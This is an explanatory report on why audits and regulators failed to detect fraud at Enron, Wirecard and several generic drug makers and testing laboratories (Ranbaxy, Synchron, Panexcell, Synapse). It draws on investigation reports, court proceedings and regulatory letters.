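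The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) concludes that much of what was wrong was never hidden from the board. The corporate secretary's notes from a May 2000 finance committee meeting describe the first Raptor, which was supposed to be a hedge, as follows: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." A hedge has to transfer risk, so even a director with no accounting training could have asked about this. Another director told the subcommittee's staff that he had received LJM2's prospectus in the post and thrown it away unread. The prospectus named two of Fastow's subordinates as principals in the partnership, and neither had the permission that Enron's code of conduct required.

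All 13 directors whom Senate staff interviewed rejected this criticism and said they had reasonably relied on management, lawyers and Andersen. They have a point about the later deals, because managers did not tell them about the creation of the third Raptor or about a restructuring in March 2001 that avoided a loss of about $500 million. But the directors had approved the original design, and they had enough information then to question it.

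### What Andersen checked and what it helped to build

In a control-reliant audit, the auditor tests the company's controls and, if they seem sound, checks fewer transactions. In May 2000 Andersen agreed to examine management's assertion that Enron's controls were adequate to produce reliable accounts. On 12 February 2001 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told the audit committee that Andersen had found no material weaknesses and would give a clean opinion on the controls. By then, executives had been skipping signatures and closing deals without approval sheets for more than a year. Powers and colleagues could not establish why Andersen had missed this, because its staff would not speak to them.

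However, Andersen's reliance on Enron's controls does not explain why it failed to expose the losses hidden in the Raptors. Its accountants advised on these entities from design to termination, for about $1.3 million, so they could learn how the entities worked without approval sheets.

Simple arithmetic shows that the accounting for LJM's first deal, in June 1999, was wrong. An entity had promised to protect Enron against a fall in the shares of Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. The promise was worth about $104 million, but the entity had only $3.75 million in cash and Enron shares valued at $80 million. Its debts exceeded its assets from the first day, so it is hard to see how outsiders could have had 3% at risk. Andersen's working papers suggest that it counted the shares at their full market price, about $130 million, and ignored a four-year ban on selling them. Andersen's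 chief executive, Joseph Berardino, admitted to Congress in December 2001 that the original judgment had been an error.

A second episode casts doubt on Andersen's records. In December 2000, two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed Enron, and Enron avoided recording a loss by letting all four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days. Andersen's Houston team accepted the guarantee and wrote in a memorandum that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. According to an amended version dated 12 October 2001, the Chicago partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss.

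Andersen was also not independent enough of Enron. Besides auditing Enron, it did internal audit work for the company and advised on transactions, a combination that Enron called an "integrated audit". Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, most directors saw this closeness as an advantage, although one worried that Andersen might be too close to management. Accounting and governance experts told the Senate that the arrangement left Andersen auditing its own work.

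Andersen's partners had private concerns about Enron. In both 1999 and 2000, the firm put Enron in its "maximum" category of client risk. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, his earnings from LJM and how much the LJM deals contributed to Enron's profits. They decided to keep the client. They also estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). A week later, two of these partners attended a meeting of Enron's audit committee, but there is no evidence that they mentioned these concerns.

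The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reports Andersen's explanation that its meeting on whether to drop Enron was a standard annual client review. From 1999, Andersen regularly told Enron's audit committee that the company's accounting carried high risks. A lawyer for one partner confirmed that Duncan had described some practices as pushing the limits, though the committee's chairman did not recall that phrase. However, the committee apparently did not hear that Andersen's partners had doubts about LJM serious enough to discuss at that meeting.

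Enron's large fees gave Andersen a motive to stay silent, but they don't prove that it stayed silent because of them. According to CFO magazine, Berardino said that Enron accounted for a fraction of 1% of Andersen's fees. That is a reasonable answer for the firm as a whole, but a weaker one for the Houston partners, whose most important client was paying $1 million a week. There is more direct evidence of pressure in March 2001, when Andersen granted Enron's request to remove Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work.

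*Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003), written for the bankruptcy court, concluded that there was enough evidence for a court to find that Andersen had been negligent and had helped Enron's officers breach their duties. The report was not a verdict, and Batson noted that Andersen could argue in its defence that Enron's own officers had taken part in the wrongdoing.

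"Control-reliant audit" therefore describes only part of the failure. It fits the broken approval process, which Andersen certified as sound. It may also fit deals in which Enron staff allegedly gave LJM unwritten promises that it would not lose money. To find such promises, an auditor would have had to look beyond Enron's files, for example to LJM2's investors. Fastow told those investors in April 2001 that LJM2 had already recovered its capital from the Raptors, which undermined the claim that its money was still at risk. Outside evidence can also be false, as forged documents later showed at Wirecard. Chewco is harder to classify, because Powers and colleagues could not establish whether Enron's staff or Andersen had been careless, or whether Fastow's subordinate had put his own interests first. The label does not fit the Raptors, which did the most damage to the accounts, because Andersen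 knew the main facts and approved the wrong accounting treatment.

### How the losses came to light

The Raptors failed because their debts to Enron grew as Enron's investments lost value, while the Enron shares they needed to pay those debts were also falling in price. By the end of March 2001, they were $504 million short. Enron promised them more of its own shares and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million, but by late summer the Raptors were hundreds of millions of dollars short again.

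Skilling, who had become chief executive, resigned on 14 August. Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, then wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron's outside lawyers looked into her concerns and told the board they had found nothing worth further investigation. The outside directors did not see the letter until Enron was collapsing.

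Andersen and Enron's accountants discovered that they had wrongly added $1 billion to shareholders' equity, the company's assets minus its debts. Enron closed the Raptors in September. On 16 October it announced a charge of $544 million after tax and a $1.2 billion cut in equity. In November it corrected its accounts going back to 1997, and within a month it was bankrupt. Andersen, whose staff had destroyed Enron documents, also went out of business.

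Andersen eventually found some of the errors, but only when it re-examined deals it had already approved. If Enron's share price had kept rising, the Raptors could have continued paying, and it is unclear what would have prompted a second review.

### Auditing the controls

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 404, the managers of a listed company must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give its own opinion on those controls. The Act also bars auditors from doing internal audit work and several kinds of consulting for the companies they audit, and it created a public body to inspect audit firms.

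Requiring audits of controls was an odd response to Enron, because Enron had already hired Andersen to examine its controls and was about to receive a clean opinion on them. The new audits follow stricter standards, and the inspections give auditors a reason to do them carefully. Still, the ban on consulting addressed Andersen's failure more directly.

Research on section 404 suggests that it had some benefit. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that accruals, the part of reported profit based on estimates and timing instead of cash received, were less reliable at companies that disclosed weak controls. Accruals improved when auditors confirmed that a company had fixed the weakness, but companies that fix their controls may be improving in other ways too, so this does not prove that the audits caused the change. Iliev (2010) had a better comparison, because companies with less than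 $75 million in publicly held shares could delay compliance. Among companies near that threshold, those that had to comply reported more cautious profits, but the costs lowered the market value of small firms.

Rice and Weber (2012) tested whether companies disclosed weak controls before correcting their accounts. They studied companies whose accounting errors stemmed from such weaknesses. Only a minority had disclosed the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and most had clean reports on their controls. The proportion that disclosed fell over time. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to disclose. The sample contains only companies with faulty accounts, so it cannot show how often a clean report on controls is mistaken.

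## Why did years of clean audits not reveal that Wirecard's cash was missing?

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites and was one of Germany's most admired technology companies. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts without reservation for almost a decade. On 22 June 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing, and it was insolvent within days. Investors and creditors lost billions of euros (The Irish Times, *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*).

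Enron's auditor knew the main facts about the worst deals, whereas EY, Wirecard's auditor, had false documents as evidence that the money existed.

### A business run through other companies

When a customer pays by card, a bank known as an acquirer collects the money for the merchant. Wirecard owned such a bank, but said that in parts of Asia it passed its merchants on to partner companies and earned a share of the fees. It called this arrangement third-party acquiring. According to Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, a report to the German parliament in April 2021, the partners supposedly processed the payments and did the acquiring bank's work, while Wirecard found the merchants and looked after them.

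The three main partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard reported that third-party acquiring produced half of its revenue and all of its profit. The profit did not reach Wirecard's own bank accounts. The company said it went into accounts run by a trustee, as security in case merchants could not pay for refunds. The reported balance grew with the reported profits until it made up about a quarter of the company's total assets.

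This made Wirecard unusually hard to audit. An auditor can normally check a company's sales against the money arriving in its bank account. At Wirecard, the partners held the sales records and the trustee held the cash records, so EY had to go to outsiders to check either.

### What EY received, and from whom

Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner led the parliament's special investigation of EY's work. In an addendum on the 2018 audit, quoted by The Irish Times, he found that EY seemed to have checked the existence and amount of the partner revenue "only indirectly through balance confirmations" from the partners and the trustee. Wirecard's data were not detailed enough to trace individual transactions. In earlier audits, EY had relied on what executives told it on several important questions.

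| What EY needed to know | What it relied on | Who supplied it | Evidence at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the partners process the payments? | Confirmations of balances | The partners | Transaction records in the partners' payment systems |
| Did the cash exist? | Confirmations of balances | The trustee | A reply from the bank to EY |
| What explained the gaps? | Spoken assurances | Wirecard's executives | Contracts and records held by others |

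Wambach thought EY should have examined the payment systems of two of the partners, Al Alam and Senjo, but found that no complete examination took place in 2018. The Irish Times reported that EY also failed for several years to ask a bank in Singapore about accounts in which Wirecard claimed to have large sums. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had instead used documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

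A confirmation obtained at its source works differently:

1. The auditor looks up the bank's address independently, without asking the client.
2. The account holder authorises the bank to answer.
3. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank.
4. The bank checks its own records and replies directly to the auditor.

A letter that the bank sends directly to the auditor may look exactly like one that the client hands over, with the same letterhead and balance, but the client has had no opportunity to write it, alter it or choose who answers. The bank also knows whether the account exists, who owns it and whether anyone else has a claim on the money, while a trustee can only repeat what the bank's records are supposed to contain.

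Wirecard had chosen the trustee arrangement, and EY could not tell from the trustee's letter whether the trustee was honest. EY could argue that the letter was more than Wirecard's own word because a trustee is an outsider, but that would be a fair point only if the trustee had been independent. EY would probably also have needed the trustee's permission to get an answer from the bank, because the trustee was the bank's customer. If the trustee had refused, EY would at least have known that it could not verify the largest item of cash in the accounts.

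### Why matching documents proved so little

EY had confirmations from the partners of what they owed and from the trustee of what it held, and Wirecard's books matched both. Independent sources are unlikely to invent the same number, so their agreement is good evidence, but agreement is poor evidence when one person can decide what every source writes.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a client's cash is missing, then receives three matching confirmations. If the cash exists, all three will match 95% of the time. If it is missing, and each of three independent senders has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming it, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 1,000. Three matches therefore lower the chance that the cash is missing from 2% to about 1 in 47,000.

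Now suppose that a single fraudster controls all three senders and produces matching documents 90% of the time. Three matching documents then lower the chance that the cash is missing only from 2% to 1.9%. A fourth confirmation from the same senders would hardly help. But if a bank would confirm a real balance 95% of the time and a missing one 1% of the time, its confirmation would reduce the chance from 1.9% to about 0.02%.

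These numbers are invented, and a real auditor would not know whether the senders were independent. That uncertainty is a reason to ask the bank directly, because its answer is useful whether or not they were.

Wambach's addendum listed inconsistencies in the confirmation documents from Wirecard's partners and the trustee that could have alarmed EY. Someone who read the file carefully might have become suspicious, but consistent forgeries would not have contained these clues.

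### What investigators found in EY's files

The parliamentary committee appointed Wambach and three colleagues in March 2021 and gave them a month to help it judge whether the fraud could have come to light sooner. Rödl & Partner describe reading the audit files on EY's laptops at its Berlin office, on working days between 8 am and 6 pm, unable to download anything or take screenshots. They concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016.

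The team found that EY had studied the partner business intensively. EY's working papers for 2015 described at length how third-party acquiring was supposed to operate. The auditors understood the process well enough to explain each step, but they had not established that anyone carried it out.

According to The Irish Times, Wambach found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had missed signs of fraud risk and had not fully applied professional guidelines. Florian Toncar, a member of parliament and former lawyer, called the later addendum on 2018 "50 pages of dynamite for EY".

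Wambach's team also depended on records. It followed the auditing profession's rule "Not documented, not done", so it treated any work that EY had not recorded as not performed. It did not verify that the files were complete, and Rödl & Partner acknowledge that other documents might have led to different findings, so EY may have done some checks that its files do not show. The rule is still reasonable for a request asking a bank to confirm more than a billion euros, because an auditor would be expected to keep such an important document.

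Germany's audit regulator, APAS, also considered EY's audits at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, according to people with direct knowledge of its investigation cited by The Irish Times. APAS had informed prosecutors of possible criminal conduct in late 2020, but it did not establish criminal intent. In 2023 it fined EY €500,000 and barred the firm from taking on listed audit clients in Germany for two years.

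EY appealed the sanctions but later dropped the appeal. It said it disagreed with some of the findings but accepted the sanctions to end the proceedings. The firm has repeatedly said that the fraud deceived it and that its auditors acted "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith". It has also said it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner.

Deception explains the false documents in EY's files well. It is a weaker explanation for why EY did not ask the bank in Singapore for a balance, because an auditor can do that without suspecting a crime. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the criminal trial of Wirecard's managers, said in court that if EY had acted differently, the matter would have come to light more than a year earlier. EY was not a defendant in that trial, and no court has yet ruled on its conduct on that basis.

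### The warnings and the two regulators

EY had reasons to look harder. In late summer 2016 it learned of a whistleblower's allegations, which its forensic specialists investigated in Project Ring. EY was still making demands of Wirecard's management in March 2017, but it approved the 2016 accounts. Rödl & Partner devote a chapter to how EY reached that opinion. The press had also been questioning Wirecard's figures, and in early 2019 journalists published serious allegations about whether the partner business existed.

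The German authorities had the same press reports. At the time, two bodies supervised the accounts of listed companies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined them first, and BaFin, the financial regulator, could intervene if that was not enough. In 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators in the European Union, published *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines*, which assessed how both bodies had handled Wirecard.

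FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts in 2015 and 2016. ESMA's reviewers thought FREP should have looked more closely at the money customers owed Wirecard and shown more scepticism in handling allegations from whistleblowers and the media. FREP did not select the 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination at the time, despite the continuing allegations, and BaFin did not ask it to.

BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's half-year accounts for 2018. By early 2019 the press was directly questioning the partner business, but BaFin and FREP did not extend the examination to it until October. FREP was also sometimes slow to request contact with people who might have had useful information.

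BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but it neither requested nor received enough detail from FREP to judge that work properly. The FAA had faced a similar circular problem with MCAS on the 737 MAX. BaFin and FREP also misunderstood what the other could do about suspected fraud. ESMA found that both had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but may have lacked the power to obtain the information from auditors and others that would have supported such a suspicion.

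EY had already approved the accounts that FREP and BaFin were examining. Its clean opinion relied on confirmations from the trustee and the partners, so it gave the regulators no additional evidence that the cash existed, although a regulator might reasonably find a clean opinion from a large audit firm reassuring. None of the three institutions had independently established the balance at the bank.

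BaFin's most visible action was against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it imposed a two-month ban on new bets that the company's share price would fall, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including two Financial Times journalists, for suspected market manipulation. Some investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator trusted the company.

ESMA's reviewers judged that both bodies had enough skilled people for the case, but they were more concerned about BaFin's independence. Some members of its market abuse team had traded in securities related to Wirecard, and BaFin had reported to the finance ministry in such detail that the ministry could have influenced its decisions. The reviewers found no concrete evidence that it had. They tried to judge the case without hindsight, although nobody can do that completely.

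### KPMG's audit and the banks' answer

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, for a special audit in October 2019, after the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not determine whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It had not received the necessary transaction data, and the partners and the former trustee had not cooperated fully. It also lacked sufficient evidence for about €1 billion said to be in the trustee accounts.

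A few days before KPMG's report appeared, Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. This was misleading even if it was literally true, because KPMG had been unable to establish whether the revenue was real, and a company normally has to show that it is. KPMG and EY both had trouble obtaining outside evidence, but KPMG reported that the evidence was missing, while EY accepted a substitute.

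By then, Wirecard was claiming that a new trustee held the money at two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. In June 2020, while EY was auditing the 2019 accounts, both banks said that the documents listing the balances were forgeries and that Wirecard was not their customer. EY refused to approve the accounts. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

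The banks could expose the fraud just by checking whether they had the accounts. They did not need access to Wirecard's books or any knowledge of third-party acquiring. A clever accounting analysis of the partner business might have raised suspicions for years without settling the matter as quickly.

Even a document from a bank can be false. Both Philippine banks said that junior employees appeared to have been involved in producing the forged papers. A certificate from a branch could therefore have deceived an auditor, and writing to the head office would have offered a better chance of an honest answer. Another possible check was to have the trustee transfer several hundred million euros of the money to an account that Wirecard held in Germany, which would have been far harder to fake than a bank statement.

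### The trial and the claims against EY

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with two other former managers. He says that he is innocent, that the partner business was real, and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who disappeared in 2020, diverted the profits without his knowledge. If so, EY's auditors would have been right that the business existed but wrong about where the money was.

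The judges have rejected this account. On 14 September 2026, Födisch said that extensive investigation had found no sign of the partner business, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports. He also said there was no sign of the alleged theft and called Braun's theory speculation. Wirecard's insolvency administrator had already concluded that the business probably never existed. Oliver Bellenhaus, one of Braun's co-defendants, has confirmed the main points of the prosecution's case.

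The judges made their statement before the verdict, which the court plans to deliver on 14 January 2027 after more than 300 days of hearings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). In early December 2026, the prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted, and Braun had asked for a full day for his closing statement, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

Shareholders have mainly pursued EY because it is solvent. About 50,000 shareholders filed claims worth €8.5 billion in Wirecard's insolvency, against available assets of €650 million (Fiedler, 2025, *BGH*). The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided that their claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors. Shareholders will receive something only if assets remain after those creditors have been paid (Reiter and Kleinmann, 2026, *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*).

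In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice also upheld a ruling that kept claims against EY out of the investors' model case, a procedure that settles questions common to many lawsuits. Knauth (2026), in *Wirecard-Skandal*, explains that the procedure covers only claims about false information given to the market. The lower court had held that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the false accounts together with EY's opinion.

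Investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor. Their lawyers welcomed the ruling because they want to resume lawsuits suspended during the model case, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Investors may recover little even if they prove negligence, because EY's civil liability would be capped at €4 million without a finding of criminal intent, according to The Irish Times.

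Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is also suing EY, has had more success getting evidence. On 11 December 2025, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that auditors must let the companies they audit inspect the audit files, according to the law firm SZA. The administrator can therefore check EY's records for what EY asked the trustee and the banks.

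## How did generic drug makers win approval with falsified data?

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine. Its maker does not have to repeat the large trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. In the United States, the maker files a shorter application with the FDA. The application must show that the copy contains the same active ingredient and is stable, meaning it keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date. The copy must also be bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it at a similar rate and to a similar extent as the original, as the FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) explains.

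A generic drug's maker, or a laboratory it hires, runs the stability and absorption tests, and the FDA mostly reads the reports. The results look like product evidence because the drug itself is tested, but the agency receives process evidence, a record of how someone else checked the product. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, said in 2009 that it depended on this information "to be truthful", according to *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013).

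Companies had abused this trust before. In the late 1980s, several generic makers fabricated data and bribed FDA officials. The agency then required three large trial batches, a plant inspection and absorption tests by an independent company. But companies still had a lot to gain by moving fast, because the first to successfully challenge a patent got six months without generic competition. During that time it could charge up to 80% of the brand's price. Afterward, the price fell to about 5% of the brand's price.

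### The whistleblower at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drug maker. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had found identical results for different patients at Vimta, a laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines. Vimta later said it had carried out its studies as required and had not known what Ranbaxy sent to the WHO. Kumar asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed Ranbaxy's research information, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators.

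Thakur's team found that many applications used data from other products or invented data. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had gotten approved in Brazil since 2000. Late in 2004, Kumar told a board committee that the data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries had fabricated elements. He proposed withdrawing the compromised drugs and informing regulators, but got no support and resigned within two days. Thakur left in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

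Eban's account draws on interviews and more than 1,000 confidential company documents, and Kumar confirmed what happened at the board meeting. A former Ranbaxy official disputes part of Thakur's story. In *Ranbaxy drugs cleared FDA test before import alert*, Dey reports that Malvinder Singh, who became chief executive in 2006, said nobody had ever reported wrongdoing to the company's leaders. But Eban found that executives had copied Singh on many emails about missing and mismatched data.

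### Almost three months' notice

When the FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India in December 2004, it found nothing wrong. After hearing from Thakur, the agency planned another visit. In an internal memorandum, it advised the inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because the informant had said that Ranbaxy fabricated papers overnight. Thakur's team had heard that staff left one backdated procedure in a steam room to make it look old.

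The FDA nevertheless gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as it normally did for overseas inspections. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were "camped out" at the plants, producing documents for the inspectors. Inspections in the United States were unannounced and could last six weeks, whereas those abroad sometimes lasted less than a week. In 2009 regulators inspected 11% of foreign plants, compared with 40% of domestic ones.

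Despite the notice, the inspectors who arrived at Paonta Sahib in February 2006 found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that no logbooks identified the stability samples. The main difference from 2004 was that Thakur had told the FDA where to look. A surprise visit would have given Ranbaxy less time to prepare, but inspectors without his information might still have missed the evidence.

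Advance notice may have helped Ranbaxy more at its Dewas plant. In 2005 the head of stability testing there had written that data were not available for any of 22 high-priority products. The FDA inspected Dewas in early 2006 and found problems but judged them not significant. After another visit in 2008, it reported significant violations. The comparison is imperfect because Ranbaxy had decided to move its production for the American market from Dewas to Paonta Sahib.

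### Samples in a refrigerator

To test stability, a drug maker stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and analyses them at fixed intervals, such as three, six and nine months. At Paonta Sahib, inspectors found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators. Cold generally slows a drug's breakdown, so refrigerating the samples can make the drug's shelf life look longer than it is. Ranbaxy had not told the FDA about the refrigerators.

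In a letter to Ranbaxy, the FDA (2009) explained how it had established that the data were false. Much of the evidence came from the company's own corrections. Ranbaxy had identified 239 refrigerated samples used for American applications. It estimated that 67 samples on a later list had been refrigerated for between 2 and 201 days, but it had no documents that clearly showed how long. It had also reported tests as months apart when staff had done them on the same day or within a few days of each other.

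Ranbaxy and a consultant rechecked 129 of the samples, and all the results were within specification. But the samples had been refrigerated, so the results could not show how well the drugs would last at room temperature. All 171 test reports on these samples had wrong dates, and in 122 instances the reported values did not match the raw data. A wider audit of 15 approved applications found 1,676 errors.

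Some errors may have been careless, but others favoured the company. In one application, Ranbaxy had recorded a pass for an impurity that exceeded its limit. It also sent the FDA two sets of corrected reports for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. One showed that samples had spent up to 116 days in the refrigerator, while the other omitted the refrigeration. Three people had prepared, checked and approved both sets.

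In March 2008 inspectors found batch records at a unit of the same plant with the signatures or initials of employees who had not been in the building on the dates shown. The signatures were supposed to confirm that one person had carried out a manufacturing step and another had verified it.

### From import ban to guilty plea

In September 2008, the FDA stopped imports of 30 drugs from Ranbaxy's plants in Paonta Sahib and Dewas. On 25 February 2009, the FDA (2009) said the Paonta Sahib plant had falsified data in approved and pending applications. It suspended scientific review of applications that relied on the plant's data until Ranbaxy could resolve the doubts about them. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that, according to regulators, 25 affected drugs had probably reached the United States.

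In January 2012 the US government filed a consent decree, a court order whose terms Ranbaxy had accepted. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* states that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for which no samples existed. The decree barred certain plants from supplying the American market until they met US standards. Ranbaxy also had to hire outside auditors, withdraw applications that contained false data, and set up a separate office to check the reliability of its data. In its defense, Ranbaxy pointed to its new managers and new majority owner, the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo. BioPharm International reported that Arun Sawhney, Ranbaxy's chief executive, said he was disappointed by the past conduct but proud of the corrections.

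The problems continued after the decree. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* records bans on two more Indian plants, in September 2013 and January 2014. Sun Pharma, which took over Ranbaxy, received a non-compliance letter about one of these plants in 2023.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. A notice from the inspector general of the health department (HHS), *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013), calls it the largest drug safety settlement with a generic maker up to that time. Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013) sets out the terms. One felony was for selling adulterated drugs, two were for failing to file reports, and four were for making false statements to the FDA. The $500 million consisted of $150 million in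 criminal penalties and a $350 million civil settlement, from which Thakur received about $48.6 million.

These admissions are narrower than Thakur's allegations. They cover only certain drugs from two plants and leave out most of the 40 countries in Kumar's presentation. They do confirm the refrigerated samples and the false dates. They also show that outside consultants hired by Ranbaxy warned managers in 2003 and 2005 about the failings in stability testing and manufacturing. The consultants' audits were accurate, but the FDA continued to receive false data.

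### What the FDA found when it tested the drugs

The FDA had also tested many products from Paonta Sahib and Dewas between February and May 2006, and the samples met their specifications, according to the FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008). At that briefing, which announced the import ban, officials said they had no evidence that the drugs were defective and advised patients to keep taking them. When a reporter asked why the agency had acted despite these results, Deborah Autor, the head of drug compliance, replied that sampling gave "some assurance" about quality, but that the manufacturing violations were serious enough to justify a ban.

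Ranbaxy said it was pleased that the FDA's testing had given no reason to question the safety or effectiveness of its drugs, according to Health Imaging's *FDA slams Ranbaxy*. Defence lawyers made a similar argument in Law360, writing that manufacturing violations that do not affect the drug itself should generally not count as fraud against government health programmes.

The good results had at least one important exception. Eban reports that inspectors took samples of Sotret, Ranbaxy's acne drug, from Paonta Sahib in 2006, and that the samples degraded long before their expiry date. Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method. In 2013 an FDA spokesman still told Dey that the agency had found no failures when it sampled products on the American market before the ban. This could be consistent with Eban's account, because the inspectors took the Sotret samples at the factory. Autor's statement in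 2008 that all the products tested from both plants had met their specifications is harder to explain.

Ranbaxy's guilty plea supports Eban's account. The company admitted that it had not told the FDA in time that some Sotret and gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, had failed specifications after distribution. So some of its drugs were defective, although the evidence does not show what proportion.

The FDA's tests could easily have missed such defects. Eban reports that the agency tested close to 100 samples. If these had been spread evenly over the 30 drugs it later banned, each drug would have had about three samples, and three samples would miss a fault affecting one batch in ten about 73% of the time (0.9³). A chemical test of a tablet's content also does not show whether the drug will degrade before its expiry date or how well the body absorbs it, and a test for impurities finds only those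 it is designed to detect.

The FDA did not recall the drugs already in pharmacies. It told Dey that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time. The inspectors seem to have been less confident. David Nelson, a congressional investigator, told Eban that all eight inspectors who had gone to India said they would never take a Ranbaxy drug.

### Blood results that were too similar

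Generic makers usually hire contract laboratories for absorption studies. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug in separate periods while the laboratory measures the drug's concentration in their blood at set times. The laboratory then compares each volunteer's peak concentration and total absorption for the two drugs. The generic normally passes if the 90% confidence interval for the average generic-to-brand ratio of each measure lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

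In November 2019 FDA inspectors visited Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad and asked it to analyse the two halves of one study separately. The results appear in a letter that the FDA sent in 2021:

| Volunteers | Peak ratio, generic to brand (90% interval) | Total absorption ratio (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | 1.36 (1.16–1.59) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | Fail |
| 42–72 | 0.74 (0.61–0.89) | 0.75 (0.63–0.89) | Fail |
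| All 72 | 1.04 (0.90–1.19) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | Pass |

A volunteer's number on the list should not affect absorption. Here the generic gave higher concentrations than the brand in the first group and lower ones in the second, so the differences cancelled out. One way to produce this pattern is to reuse blood from the first group and swap the labels for the two drugs. A peak ratio of 1.36 would then become 1/1.36, or 0.74, which matches the second group's figure. The match for total absorption is less close (0.81 against 0.75), so a complete swap probably does not explain the whole pattern.

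The FDA also found 16 pairs of volunteers, each with one person from each group, whose blood results over time were almost identical. Inspectors then discovered a notebook that listed 14 of these pairs. A volunteer from the first group can be paired with one from the second in 1,271 ways, so the list is very unlikely to have matched by chance.

Synchron replied that a freezer custodian had used the notebook to track samples that needed repeat analysis. But 66 volunteers had such samples and the page listed only 28, and the custodian had not retrieved the relevant samples for 13 of those. Synchron also attributed the odd results to the drug's highly variable absorption. The FDA answered that high variability should make volunteers' results less alike. It accepted that Synchron's study records were complete, but said this did not make them valid.

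Another FDA letter described the same two patterns at Panexcell, a laboratory in Navi Mumbai. Studies by Synchron and Panexcell supported more than 100 and possibly 200 American applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. Citeline's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies* reports that European Union regulators recommended suspending around 100 generics that relied on Synchron. They also recommended suspending every medicine authorised using Panexcell's studies, because none had adequate data from elsewhere, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*.

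In the largest case, Spain's medicines agency found that Synapse Labs in Pune had not followed good clinical practice. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed more than 400 medicines, according to its statement *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023). Only about 35 had enough other evidence of bioequivalence, and EMA recommended suspending the rest. It confirmed the decision the next year, sparing one more product, and the suspensions became legally binding on 24 May 2024, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024). Countries could delay suspending a critical medicine for up to two years.

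At Synapse, the FDA found overlapping blood results and, in one study, ratios that varied randomly in the first half, as they should, but stayed suspiciously close to 1 in the second. In another study, Synapse had turned a failure into a pass by replacing valid results with repeat measurements. The laboratory blamed a processing error in the original results, but the FDA found that it had not properly investigated the supposed error.

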